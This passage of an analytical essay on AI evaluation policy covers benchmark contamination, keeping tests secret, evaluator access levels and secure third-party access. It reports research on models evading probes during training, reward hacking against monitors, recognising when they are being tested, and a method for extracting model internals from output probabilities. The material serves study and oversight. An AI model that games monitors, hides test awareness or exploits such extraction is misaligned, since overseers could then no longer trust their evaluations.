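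The figures are weaker evidence about the effect of the original finding, because a single average for the 22 months before the tool cannot show whether uploads rose when the finding appeared in 2024. The tool might never have existed without the finding, but someone might also have made the same discovery later or automated one of the other methods. The timing fits the view that a scientific paper helps relatively few attackers until someone turns it into usable software.

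A controlled trial could measure the effect of a publication more directly. Researchers would divide people of similar skill at random into two groups and ask both to get past the safeguards of a test model. Both groups could use anything already public, and only one would also receive the new publication:

added ability = success rate with the publication − success rate without it

Suppose that in a trial, 30% of participants completed an attack task with the publication and 28% did so without it. The publication would have added little. If only 5% had succeeded without it, the case for withholding it would be much stronger. The comparison group needs access to existing tools, or the measured difference would include the benefit of what was already available. Researchers would also need to repeat the trial at different skill levels, from beginners to experts, since an average could hide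 a large benefit to people in the middle. They could use harmless tasks that require the same skills as real attacks.

Such trials can be inconclusive. Marshall and colleagues describe one that tested whether language models from mid-2025 helped beginners with laboratory work relevant to virology. It found no statistically significant improvement overall, though the models showed signs of helping with individual steps. The trial could have missed a real effect because so many people in both groups failed to complete the work. These trials are also slow and expensive, so they are more practical for a major release than for every paper.

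Greater ability does not necessarily lead to proportionately more harm. 10a Labs also looked for applications that use models without refusals and found 1,643 on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It classified 411 of them as explicitly malicious. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. This growth began to accelerate before the new removal tool appeared, and the acceleration coincided with improvements in software that makes models easy to download and run. The number of malicious applications is only a partial measure of harm, because it doesn't show how many people used them or whether their attacks succeeded.

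## Whether disclosure spoils the measurement

The fourth premise in the argument for openness, that a revealing tool works as well in public as in secret, is false for many tests, even if no attacker ever reads them. An exam stops measuring what pupils know once they have seen the questions. Secrecy keeps such tests useful, and this reason for it is strongest for the tests people rely on, because developers have little reason to prepare for the others.

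Suppose a test has 100 items and a model can truly solve 40% of items of that kind. The model has also memorised the answers to 30 of the items, chosen at random. It gets those 30 right and solves 40% of the other 70, so its expected score is:

30 + 0.4 × 70 = 58%

If a model can solve 40% of the items on a 100-item test and has memorised the answers to 30 of them, it will score about 58%. Memorisation adds only 18 points because the model would have solved 12 of the memorised items anyway. A rival that can solve 50% and has memorised nothing would look weaker. A reader who knew how many items the model had memorised could calculate its true rate, since (58 − 30) ÷ 70 = 0.4, but readers almost never know this. A practical check is to test the model on new items of the same difficulty, where it should score about 40%.

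### Test items in training data

SWE-bench Verified is a set of programming problems that OpenAI used to test gpt-oss-120b. In each problem, a model receives a description of a fault in open-source software and has to repair it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a search for memorised answers. GPT-5, which could see the original human repair, questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. When a model seemed to remember a lot, another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models reproduced the original repair, or exact details of the problem description, for at least some problems. Gemini did so for one problem when given only its identifier.

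GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one of them required a setting called "edit_only", which the description did not clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of the software had introduced such a setting. A badly made problem can therefore reveal by accident that a model had seen the answer beforehand, because a model that had not would probably fail.

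OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the test and stopped reporting them. The audit shows that contamination was widespread among leading models but does not estimate how many points any model gained from it.

It also doesn't show that publishing the test caused the problem. The test's tasks came from 12 public software projects, and the fixes were online before the test existed. Keeping the list of tasks secret would not have removed the fixes from the training data. Even newly written items can have answers in print. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved one unpublished mathematics problem, apparently by finding a 2011 paper that the problem's author had never seen.

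### Optimising for a known test

A developer can inflate a score without training on any test items. Suppose it builds 20 versions of a model, each with a true success rate of 40%, tests them all on the same 100 items and releases the version with the highest score. Chance gives the scores a standard deviation of √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 100), or about 4.9 points. The highest of 20 independent scores is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the released version should score about 49% despite being no better than the rest. The effect is smaller in practice because versions of one model tend to fail on the same items, but a developer may make hundreds of such comparisons.

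A developer can use a test to guide its work on a model only if it has the items or can run the test at will. Commenters on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that a developer learns only how far a finished model got from its score. If the developer can run the test on demand, it can try many small models and keep whichever changes help. The commenters had no data on how much this speeds development, but their argument is a reason to treat scores and items differently, because developers can do this kind of search with published items but not with the published scores of finished models.

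Some of the resulting gains may be real, and real gains should also appear on new test items. But new items don't prevent tuning to a test's general format. Meta tuned its Llama 4 entry for LM Arena, where visitors write their own questions and there was no fixed set to leak.

### Training against a detector

Interpretability tools can fail in a similar way. If a developer penalises a model whenever a probe detects deception, the model may become more honest, or its activations may shift until the probe no longer detects the deception.

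The toy probe for formal tone shows how. A formal letter had the activation (2, 1), and the probe *w* = (0.6, 0.8) gave it a reading of 2.0. Suppose that training now penalises any reading above 0.5. The model could avoid the penalty by writing informal letters. It could also go on writing formal ones with the activation (1.5, −0.5):

0.6 × 1.5 + 0.8 × (−0.5) = 0.5

The penalty is then zero and the letter is as formal as before.

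Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, reported both honesty and evasion in models trained with a lie detector. Their detector mostly responded to whether an answer was true, but it also relied on some irrelevant features, and they wrote an answer by hand that exploited them.

The most informative experiment on the question is *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026). The researchers took two small open models that comply with harmful requests, one of them a version of Llama 3 8B without its refusals. They fitted probes to 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers, then trained each model to lower the probes' readings on its own answers. A second term in the training objective limited changes to ordinary answers. For a single probe, the penalty on each token was:

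max(0, 1 + *z*)

Here *z* is the probe's reading, positive for harmful text, so the penalty disappears once the reading falls to −1.

When the probes stayed fixed, the penalty fell to zero, but the harmfulness of the answers, rated from 0 to 1, stayed above 0.40 for every model and type of probe. The activations had moved to the harmless side of the probes' boundary while the model kept complying. When the researchers updated the probes after every training step, harmfulness fell substantially. The same method raised the honesty of a third model, Qwen3-14B, from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75 on a test that pressures models to lie.

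The information also remained in the activations. The researchers fitted new probes to the models trained with updated probes, and these new probes ranked a harmful answer above a harmless one 85 to 90% of the time, compared with 88 and 89% for the two original models. For dishonesty, the figure was 98 to 99%, compared with 99% before.

The models' behaviour improved, but they openly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. When asked how to make a bomb, one gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas, and many other answers, particularly from Mistral 7B, were garbled. The honesty training did not have this side effect. All three models were small, and the researchers did not test attacks designed to defeat their method.

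Other work from 2026 broadly supports the view that simple penalties are unreliable. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small model on tasks with loopholes that let it earn rewards dishonestly. With simple penalties from a probe or a judging model, most training runs still ended with the model exploiting the loophole, though more carefully designed monitors were more effective. The model learned what to avoid from the penalties alone, without a description of the monitor. High accuracy before training was also a poor sign that a monitor would keep working through training.

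Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, are more optimistic. They work at Goodfire, an interpretability company with an interest in showing that such training is safe. In their experiments, the original probe became much less reliable when training adjusted the model directly through the probe's calculation, but it remained largely reliable when training used the probe's score only as a reward. They could usually recover the concept by fitting a new linear probe. Wong and colleagues found evasion even when the score was used only as a reward. The two groups used different models and tasks, so it is still unclear how much evasion results from using the score only as a reward.

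Keeping detectors secret from the public does little to prevent any of this, because only the developer can train a closed model against a detector, and the developer already has it. A rule on how detectors are used would help more, such as reserving at least one for audits and keeping it out of training. Refitting a probe is a partial substitute, but it requires labelled examples, so someone must still be able to recognise the bad behaviour by other means. An auditor who finds a low deception reading also needs to know whether the developer trained the model to produce it, which is a reason for more disclosure.

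### Whether models learn to recognise published tests

Behavioural tests often have no answers to memorise, but a model's training data may include descriptions of them. Papers, system cards and news articles describe Anthropic's blackmail test, for example. A later model trained on those descriptions might recognise the scenario and behave well for that reason.

Models recognise many tests. According to *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet often identified the exact purpose of alignment tests from transcripts. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) cites an earlier study of nine leading models and 1,000 transcripts, in which the best score for telling tests from real use was 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best score on transcripts of models acting as agents was 0.95. The paper also cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned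 being tested in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six open models it studied internally distinguish tests from ordinary use. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

None of these findings isolates the effect of published descriptions. Test scenarios can look artificial to a model that has never read about them, and a model that practises on many simulated tasks during training may learn what simulations look like. More capable models may also be better at working out that they are being tested. Many other things about the model changed alongside the increase in Sonnet 4.5, so the increase cannot be used to distinguish between these explanations.

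A better study would compare published tests with similar unpublished ones, using models trained before and after publication. If recognition of the published tests rose from 50% to 70%, and recognition of the unpublished ones from 50% to 65%, publication would explain about 5 of the 20 points. Researchers could also train two models that differ only in whether their training data includes descriptions of tests.

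Publishing a description of a test could plausibly spoil its results, but so far the evidence for this is weak. It justifies simple precautions, such as withholding full transcripts or marking them so that developers can exclude them from training data, but not hiding what the test involves, because outsiders need a description to judge whether a good result means anything. Even with complete secrecy, evaluators would still have to deal with scenarios that look artificial.

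### Errors that inspection finds

Secrecy has a drawback too, because fewer people can find mistakes in a test. Three reviews in 2026 found a great many such mistakes.

| Test | Who could read the items | What reviewers examined | Faults found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Anyone | 138 of 500 problems | 59.4% of the 138 |
| SWE-bench Pro, public part | Anyone | 731 tasks automatically, then 286 of them in depth | 200 or 249 tasks, depending on the reviewers |
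| FrontierMath | Epoch AI; OpenAI for most problems; anyone for 12 | The full set of 350 problems | 147 problems, or 42% |

In the first review, OpenAI looked only at problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers examined each one. In 35.5% of them, the tests required details that a correct fix doesn't need. One problem's tests, for instance, failed any solution without a function of a particular name, which the description never gave. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not specify. The 59.4% amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. If a model could pass none of them honestly, its highest possible honest score would be about 84%, and the best reported score was already 80.9%.

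OpenAI had advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, but it withdrew this advice after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the total), and a separate panel of engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). The engineers' most common complaint, affecting 9.4% of all tasks, was weak tests, which make the benchmark too easy by letting incomplete repairs pass. The estimate that about 30% of tasks are broken could be too low, because nobody reviewed the unflagged tasks in depth.

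A mostly private test can also be corrected, as happened with FrontierMath, the set of mathematics problems that OpenAI paid for. Epoch AI, the research organisation that produced it, used AI tools to look for errors, which people then reviewed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that the June 2026 update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), all scores rose and the ranking of models stayed much the same. The errors had therefore made models look weaker at mathematics than they were.

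The fault rates can't show whether public or private tests contain more errors, because the reviewers chose items differently and looked for different things. Publication did not lead to quick correction. SWE-bench Verified had been public for 18 months before OpenAI's audit, even though three experts had checked every problem before its release. FrontierMath took about 19 months from announcement to correction. All three reviews required intensive work by specialists, and publication matters because it allows someone other than the owner to do that work. OpenAI could audit the public part of SWE-bench Pro without anyone's permission, but an outside mathematician could not have done the same with FrontierMath.

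### Undisclosed access to FrontierMath

FrontierMath's reputation depended on secrecy. The mathematicians who wrote problems signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch told them not to email the problems or use certain online editors. When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, the model scored just over 25%, while earlier models had scored below 2% (Meyer, 2025, *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*). On the day of the announcement, a line thanking OpenAI for its support was added to the benchmark's paper, but it did not mention OpenAI's access to the benchmark. That access became public in January 2025, after a contractor complained on LessWrong.

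Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms of its contract with OpenAI, which had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI could see all the problems and all the solutions except those to a planned set of 50. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to name OpenAI as the sponsor. Epoch requested this before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract allowed Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, but Epoch admitted that it had not done so consistently.

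The set of 50 was meant to let Epoch check OpenAI's results independently, but it was unfinished when o3's score appeared. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, who believed the score was accurate but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested o3 on the hidden problems. The critic Gary Marcus called the presentation of o3 manipulative and asked OpenAI to explain how it had used the material. OpenAI staff denied using the problems to guide o3's development.

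There is no clear sign that access raised the scores of OpenAI's later models. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that, on the hardest group of problems, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 that OpenAI could see (18%) and 10 of the 20 that it could not (50%), the opposite of what memorisation would produce. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% and 55% respectively. On the easier problems, it solved 52% of those for which OpenAI had the solutions and 42% of the rest, but neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences was statistically significant.

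The reliability of these comparisons depends on how well the two groups of problems match. If the hidden problems were easier, some of the benefit from access could go unnoticed. One could check this by testing a model from another company that had no access to either group and seeing whether it showed the same gap. The results also concern later models, so they cannot show how OpenAI obtained o3's original score.

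Some commenters were less concerned about cheating than about the use of the test during development. Contributors who thought they were helping to warn the public about dangerous capabilities may have given one company a private test to use in improving its models. If Epoch had disclosed the arrangement, contributors could have decided whether to take part, and readers could have treated o3's score as a developer's own result on a test the developer had seen.

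### Keeping tests useful

The usual remedy is to keep most of a test private and publish a sample. FrontierMath has 12 public problems. AILuminate, a safety test from MLCommons, has more than 24,000 prompts in each language. Maple and colleagues say these are split between a public practice set and a private official set. The sample shows outsiders what kind of questions the test contains, and a much higher score on the public part than on the private part is a sign of contamination.

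The private part of a test needs enough items to show whether a model does better on the disclosed ones. A model that scores 58% on disclosed items but can solve only 40% of comparable unseen ones should show an 18-point gap. With only 20 private items, the standard error of the private score is about 11 points, so chance could plausibly produce a gap that large. With 200 items, the standard error is about 3.5 points.

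A sample can also expose errors if the owner does not choose it. If an expert had checked 12 problems drawn at random from the original FrontierMath, about five would probably have had errors, and the chance of finding none would have been 0.58¹², or roughly 0.1%. Owners of private tests could therefore let outsiders check a few random items under a confidentiality agreement. This would still take time, since a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours.

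To test a closed model, evaluators normally have to send their private questions to the developer's servers, where the developer could record them. A contract that forbids the developer to keep the questions would help. For material that evaluators post online, passwords would help, as would canary strings, which are distinctive pieces of text that mark a document for exclusion from training data. Passwords and canary strings work better against accidental contamination than against a developer who wants to cheat.

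Replacing test items limits the damage from a leak, because the memorised answers soon no longer affect scores. Harder replacements also fix a test that has become too easy, which secrecy can't do. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, so the test can hardly distinguish a better model, even if Epoch keeps the problems secret. But new items are expensive and may have faults, as SWE-bench Pro did. Scores from before and after a replacement are comparable only if the evaluator runs some of the same models on both versions.

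Delayed release works well alongside replacement. Once an evaluator retires items, a leak no longer matters, so it can publish them and let outsiders look for mistakes in past results. But outsiders may find a serious mistake only after a company has relied on the score to release a model. Delay also does not help with questions whose answers are dangerous, since a laboratory method for working with a virus may be just as hazardous five years later.

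An evaluator can keep a test hidden and still let others check that it was not altered to suit the results. Before testing, the evaluator puts the items, answers and scoring rules in a file, adds a long random string so that nobody can guess the contents, and publishes the file's cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file. Finding a different file with the same hash is practically impossible. After testing, the evaluator publishes the file, and anyone can recalculate the hash to confirm that nothing has changed. The items are then public, so the evaluator needs new ones for the next round.

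A dishonest evaluator could commit to several tests by publishing a hash of each, then reveal only the one with the most convenient result. Each commitment should therefore go in a public register that also records which models the evaluator intends to test. A hash does not show whether the questions are good or who saw them beforehand. It would not have settled the dispute over o3, because OpenAI could have had every problem without the file changing. To settle that kind of dispute, the evaluator would also have to publish a dated list of everyone who had access to the questions and everyone who paid for them.

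## How much access examiners need

Secret questions and a published hash make a test more trustworthy, but what the test can show also depends on how much access the tester has to the model. An evaluator who can only send prompts and read answers cannot check the same claims as one who can record activations or retrain a copy. Access matters to the argument for lighter rules in two ways. Outsiders need it to check what developers say (premise 5), and if using a revealing tool harmed no one (premise 1), developers would have little reason to limit access.

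### What each depth of access can establish

Black-box access covers only a model's outputs, grey-box access adds some of its internal values, and white-box access adds the rest of its internals, including gradients, and the ability to fine-tune it. Charnock and colleagues, who tried to make these labels precise in January 2026, define black-box access more broadly than the name suggests. It can include the model's written reasoning, versions saved at different points in training, a helpful-only version, and the ability to switch off the filters that screen prompts and answers, though ordinary customers get almost none of these.

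An evaluator with all of this can confirm a dangerous capability or a failed safeguard, and can often tell whether a model is refusing a task or is unable to do it. Ruling out a hidden danger is much harder, because evaluators can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. They will probably miss a backdoor that responds to one unusual phrase.

Grey-box access makes measurements more precise. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a harmful yes-or-no request once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks 100 times has a 0.999¹⁰⁰ chance, or about 90%, of never seeing it happen. An evaluator who can read the output probabilities can see the 0.001 probability after one query. This advantage is smaller for long answers, because a model can express the same harmful content in too many ways for anyone to add up all their probabilities. Grey-box evaluators can also fine-tune the model on their own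 data, which Charnock and colleagues consider especially valuable for models that users will be able to modify.

With white-box access, evaluators can use gradients to search for weaknesses, alter activations, run probes, and fine-tune the model towards any objective. In research on open models, these methods have uncovered harmful behaviour that prompting missed. But as of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no external evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model. The evidence for its value therefore came from open models and developers' own staff.

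Even full access cannot prove a model safe. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a statement with more than 100 contributors, points out that the worst behaviour found in an assessment is only a lower bound on how badly the model could behave. Deeper access should bring the finding closer to the true worst case, but no established method can measure the remaining gap.

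### Information and time

Some facts about a model are hard to learn through testing alone. A model that fails a dangerous task may lack the ability, or it may be following a line in its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. An evaluator who can read the system prompt can check for such a line. Charnock and colleagues sort useful information into training data, deployment settings, the developer's own evaluation results, and safety measures. For each, they distinguish minimal, substantial and comprehensive disclosure.

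An examiner can get very little access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, once received an assurance from OpenAI that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such an assurance discloses almost nothing, but the evaluator has to take it on trust. Anthropic has given METR much more. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, draws on a version of the report containing five passages omitted from the public one, a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. For a 2025 review, METR also interviewed key employees. Documents and interviews can expose a weak argument in a risk report that testing the model might not reveal, but the evaluator still depends on the company's own measurements.

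What an evaluator can do with either kind of access depends on how long they have it. The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With three weeks or less, evaluators can run the tests they already have and find obvious weaknesses. They usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones to the model, or repeat the ones that failed. Longer evaluations take up more of the developer's staff time and may delay a release. The model may also change while outsiders are testing it, in which case their results describe a version that nobody will use.

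One kind of access can partly make up for another. Output probabilities save time because the evaluator needs fewer samples, whereas long internal reports are of little use to an evaluator with only four days to read them. But Charnock and colleagues don't think the three kinds of access are interchangeable, since even a complete description of the training data would not let a black-box evaluator find a well-hidden backdoor.

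### Levels AL1 to AL3

Charnock and colleagues combine model access, information and time into three levels, each of which includes everything in the level below.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box, with written reasoning, a helpful-only version and filters that can be switched off | Adds output probabilities, sampling controls, fine-tuning on the evaluator's data and filter responses | Adds all activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards any objective and direct tests of filters |
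| Information | Minimal, except for details of safety filters | Adds tool settings and a detailed account of internal evaluation methods | Adds the make-up of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, and filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Possible use | Minor update or low-risk model | Significant jump in capability | Step change in capability, or a release that depends on the results |
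| Proposed match in the EU Code | "Best practice" | "The state of the art" | "More innovative" |

The tests of Sonnet 4.5 gave evaluators less time than even AL1 requires, regardless of their depth of access. Charnock and colleagues believe developers could offer the more demanding AL2 today, and companies have already granted most of its parts separately. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic have shown government testers in the UK and the US several versions of their safety classifiers, along with known vulnerabilities.

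The bottom row of the table is an interpretation, since the Code names the three standards without attaching methods to them. Charnock and colleagues warn that meeting one of the first two might not be enough to comply. The match is also somewhat circular, because they derived AL1 and AL2 largely from access that companies had already given. If companies had given less, the same reasoning would have produced a lower standard. Whatever the Code's legal force, an evaluator would do better to start from the claim that needs checking and ask what access that requires.

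### Unspoken awareness and the demand for parity

A model's awareness that it is being evaluated can leave outsiders without reliable evidence of its alignment. According to Casper and Mindermann, this happened to Apollo Research with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's own staff could at least try to counteract that awareness by steering the model.

The model's written reasoning may also reveal only a small part of the problem. Anthropic used probes and a tool that puts activations into words to look for signs of awareness inside Claude Mythos Preview. According to Apollo Research, these methods showed unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for expressed awareness. In other work with natural language autoencoders, Anthropic found signs of unspoken awareness 16% of the time.

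Apollo does not report the number or type of transcripts behind these rates, so the difference between 6.5% and 16% does not establish an increase. False alarms could also account for much of a rate this low. If the tools wrongly flagged 5% of the transcripts in which the model suspected nothing, they could report 6.5% when the true rate was about 1.6%. The figures are good evidence that awareness can go unspoken, but weaker evidence of how often it does.

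Writing with AVERI, an institute concerned with AI auditing, Apollo wants external evaluators to have access to at least written reasoning, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, and activations. It also wants parity, meaning that if a developer's own evaluators relied on some form of access, outsiders should get something functionally equivalent unless the developer shows that the access was unnecessary or that an alternative worked as well. For example, if Anthropic steers against evaluation awareness in its own tests, Apollo would expect to be able to do the same.

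Under parity, nobody needs to decide in advance which methods matter, because examiners get the ones the developer uses. Developers also have little basis to object that a method is too experimental to offer when they have already used it. The weakness of parity is that a company that does little internal testing would owe outsiders very little, which the minimum list partly fixes. Without such a list, parity could also discourage a developer from trying a new method, since it would then have to share it.

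"Functionally equivalent" is also open to dispute. A developer could let outsiders turn evaluation awareness down without showing them the activations or the steering direction. This would protect its secrets, but the outsiders would have to trust that the direction worked. Anthropic's steering left much of Opus 4.6's unspoken awareness in place in the blackmail scenario, and an outsider who could only adjust the steering could not have discovered this. An equivalent service would have to include some readings from inside the model, and probably the random control directions too.

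### What outputs can give away

Developers have a serious reason to limit even read-only access. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues used ordinary paid access to recover part of the internals of commercial models from their output probabilities, without altering the models.

The attack exploits the model's last step, from its list of internal numbers to a score for every token. Imagine a model with two internal numbers, *h*₁ and *h*₂, and a vocabulary of three words:

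score for "yes" = *h*₁

score for "no" = *h*₂

score for "maybe" = *h*₁ + *h*₂

One prompt might produce the scores 2, 1 and 3, and another 1, 4 and 5. Someone who sees only the scores will notice that the third is always the sum of the other two, and can conclude that the model has two internal numbers rather than three. Similarly, anyone who collected more than 2,880 sets of scores from the larger gpt-oss model would find that only 2,880 were independent, and would then know the model's width, which is the length of its internal list. The logarithms of the output probabilities work just as well, since they differ from the scores only by a constant. Further calculation recovers the matrix that produces the scores, up to a change of coordinates.

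Carlini and colleagues extracted this entire matrix from two of OpenAI's older models, Ada and Babbage, for under $20, and found that the models' widths were 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the exact width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they withheld at OpenAI's request, and estimated that extracting its full matrix would cost less than $2,000 in queries. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces afterwards to make the attack harder.

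Stealing one matrix does not give anyone a working model. The result still matters because Carlini and colleagues obtained it with access that paying customers had at the time, and Charnock and colleagues treat it as a warning about grey-box access in particular. White-box access reveals the same fact without an attack, because anyone who receives a raw list of activations can count the numbers in it. Premise 1 therefore needs a qualification. Running a probe or recording probabilities does nothing to the model, but it can still harm the developer, and possibly others if it helps someone rebuild the model without its safeguards.

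### RUSI's map of the risks

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, set out to map such risks systematically. Their report, published in May by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, draws on three online workshops and individual consultations with 39 experts, including evaluators, security specialists, officials and people from AI companies. Google supported the project. As a developer of closed models, it has an interest in caution about access, but some participants were evaluators, who have an interest in broader access.

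The matrix rates types of access against seven categories of risk: theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities, tampering, bypassing safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that continues after it should have ended. The full table adds a column for harmful use, which Hurel and colleagues regard as an outcome of the other risks. Their summary counts six types of access, but the table splits them into eight rows. Thirteen combinations of access and risk received the highest rating.

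| Type of access | Risks with the highest rating |
|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Bypassing safeguards |
| Reading the model's internals | Theft of the model; accidental exposure |
| Changing the model's internals | Tampering; bypassing safeguards; harmful use; access that continues too long |
| Configuration, such as system prompts | None |
| Training data | Reconstruction of capabilities; accidental exposure |
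| Evaluation data and results | Accidental exposure |
| Tools and working environment | Access that continues too long |
| Computing infrastructure | Stolen credentials; access that continues too long |

A high rating in the matrix means that an attack would be much harder without that type of access, not that the attack is likely or that giving an evaluator that access adds much risk. Queries rate high for bypassing safeguards because persuading a model to drop its refusals requires querying it, but every customer can do that. The matrix does not estimate the extra risk of giving an evaluator something that the public lacks, which would be more useful to most developers. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical.

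The matrix does support a distinction between revealing and acting, but not the one the argument for lighter rules needs. Reading a model's internals mainly threatens the developer's secrets, while changing them mainly threatens the model's behaviour. Changing them has the most high ratings, four, and Hurel and colleagues consider it the riskiest kind of access. For theft of the model, though, reading is rated high and changing only medium.

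Tampering seems easier to contain than leaks. If an evaluator works on a separate copy that the developer later deletes, any backdoor the evaluator plants is deleted too, but deleting the copy does not undo a leak. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the complete weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. A rule that scrutinised every request to change a model but automatically approved every request to read one would not have flagged this risk.

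Hurel and colleagues, writing for RUSI, borrow the labels AL1 to AL3 from Charnock and colleagues, whose scheme they hope might become a common vocabulary, but they define the levels differently. The original scheme lets an evaluator see the model's written reasoning and system prompt at AL1, while the RUSI version doesn't allow this until AL2. A contract that promised "AL1 access" could therefore either include or exclude them.

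### Controlled interfaces, enclaves and contracts

Meta's leak was possible because researchers received the model's weights. Evaluators rarely need a copy. With a controlled interface, the model stays on the developer's servers and the evaluator sends instructions, such as to fine-tune the model or read certain activations. The developer can restrict the interface to what the task requires. For example, the interface could accept a probe from the evaluator and return only the probe's reading, which is a single number, instead of thousands of activation values.

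Such restrictions also need a limit on the number of readings. In the toy model with the activation (2, 1), an evaluator could submit the direction (1, 0) and get back 2, then submit (0, 1) and get back 1. Those two harmless-looking readings would reveal the whole activation. For a model the size of the larger gpt-oss, 2,880 readings of the same token would reveal its whole activation at any one layer. The 2024 attack on output probabilities similarly combined many answers that each revealed little.

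Bulk copying is harder when evaluators work on site, using the developer's computers and reading sensitive documents in a supervised room. Other industries routinely use such arrangements, according to Charnock and colleagues. On-site work protects files better than ideas, since an evaluator who examines several companies can take what they learn at one to the next without copying anything. It also takes up the company's staff time, often in the weeks before a release.

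A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator cannot read. An evaluator could use one to test a closed model without showing the developer the questions or seeing the model's weights. Charnock and colleagues report that enclaves still require everyone involved to be online at once, and that privacy-preserving tools in general must become more efficient for very large computations.

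Contracts and logs work by deterrence. A confidentiality agreement cannot stop a leak, but it lets the developer sue over one, and a record of every session helps to show who was responsible. Both have drawbacks for the evaluation. The developer may learn from the logs exactly what the evaluator tested and how, and an agreement that protects trade secrets can also give the developer control over unwelcome findings. Expiry dates on passwords have no such drawback. They address stolen credentials and access that continues too long, two risks in Hurel and colleagues' matrix that can make all the others worse.

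Attackers also target evaluators. In 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, which worked only for public models, and had later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. The theft would have been much more serious if the key had given access to an unreleased model without refusals.

In the table of safeguards that Hurel and colleagues propose, the developer is responsible for every technical measure, while responsibility for nearly all the procedures and contracts is shared. The company under examination therefore builds and runs the examiner's equipment, which is probably unavoidable for a closed model. Casper and Mindermann describe a solid academic consensus that deeper access improves scrutiny and that secure infrastructure can provide it, though they acknowledge some remaining trade-offs and a gap in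 implementation. The consensus is not entirely independent of the taxonomy, since Stephen Casper helped write both, but its wide range of contributors gives it some weight.

### Evaluators inside the company

Levels AL1 to AL3 describe a time-limited examination, usually shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a company may use a model internally long before the public does, and a misaligned model could do damage in that time. Apollo maintains that testing the final version could not have caught problems like the one behind July's attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on company procedures that evaluators cannot assess by prompting the model, such as whether monitoring covers every copy in use.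 Apollo proposes that evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, a service it has been preparing to offer.

In a September 2026 essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, Anthropic promised to host embedded evaluators, and OpenAI pledged the same month to match it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced that a team from METR had started work. Anthropic says it is hosting evaluators because it wants to be accountable for its decisions but cannot publish all the information behind them, some of which would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators would see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions.

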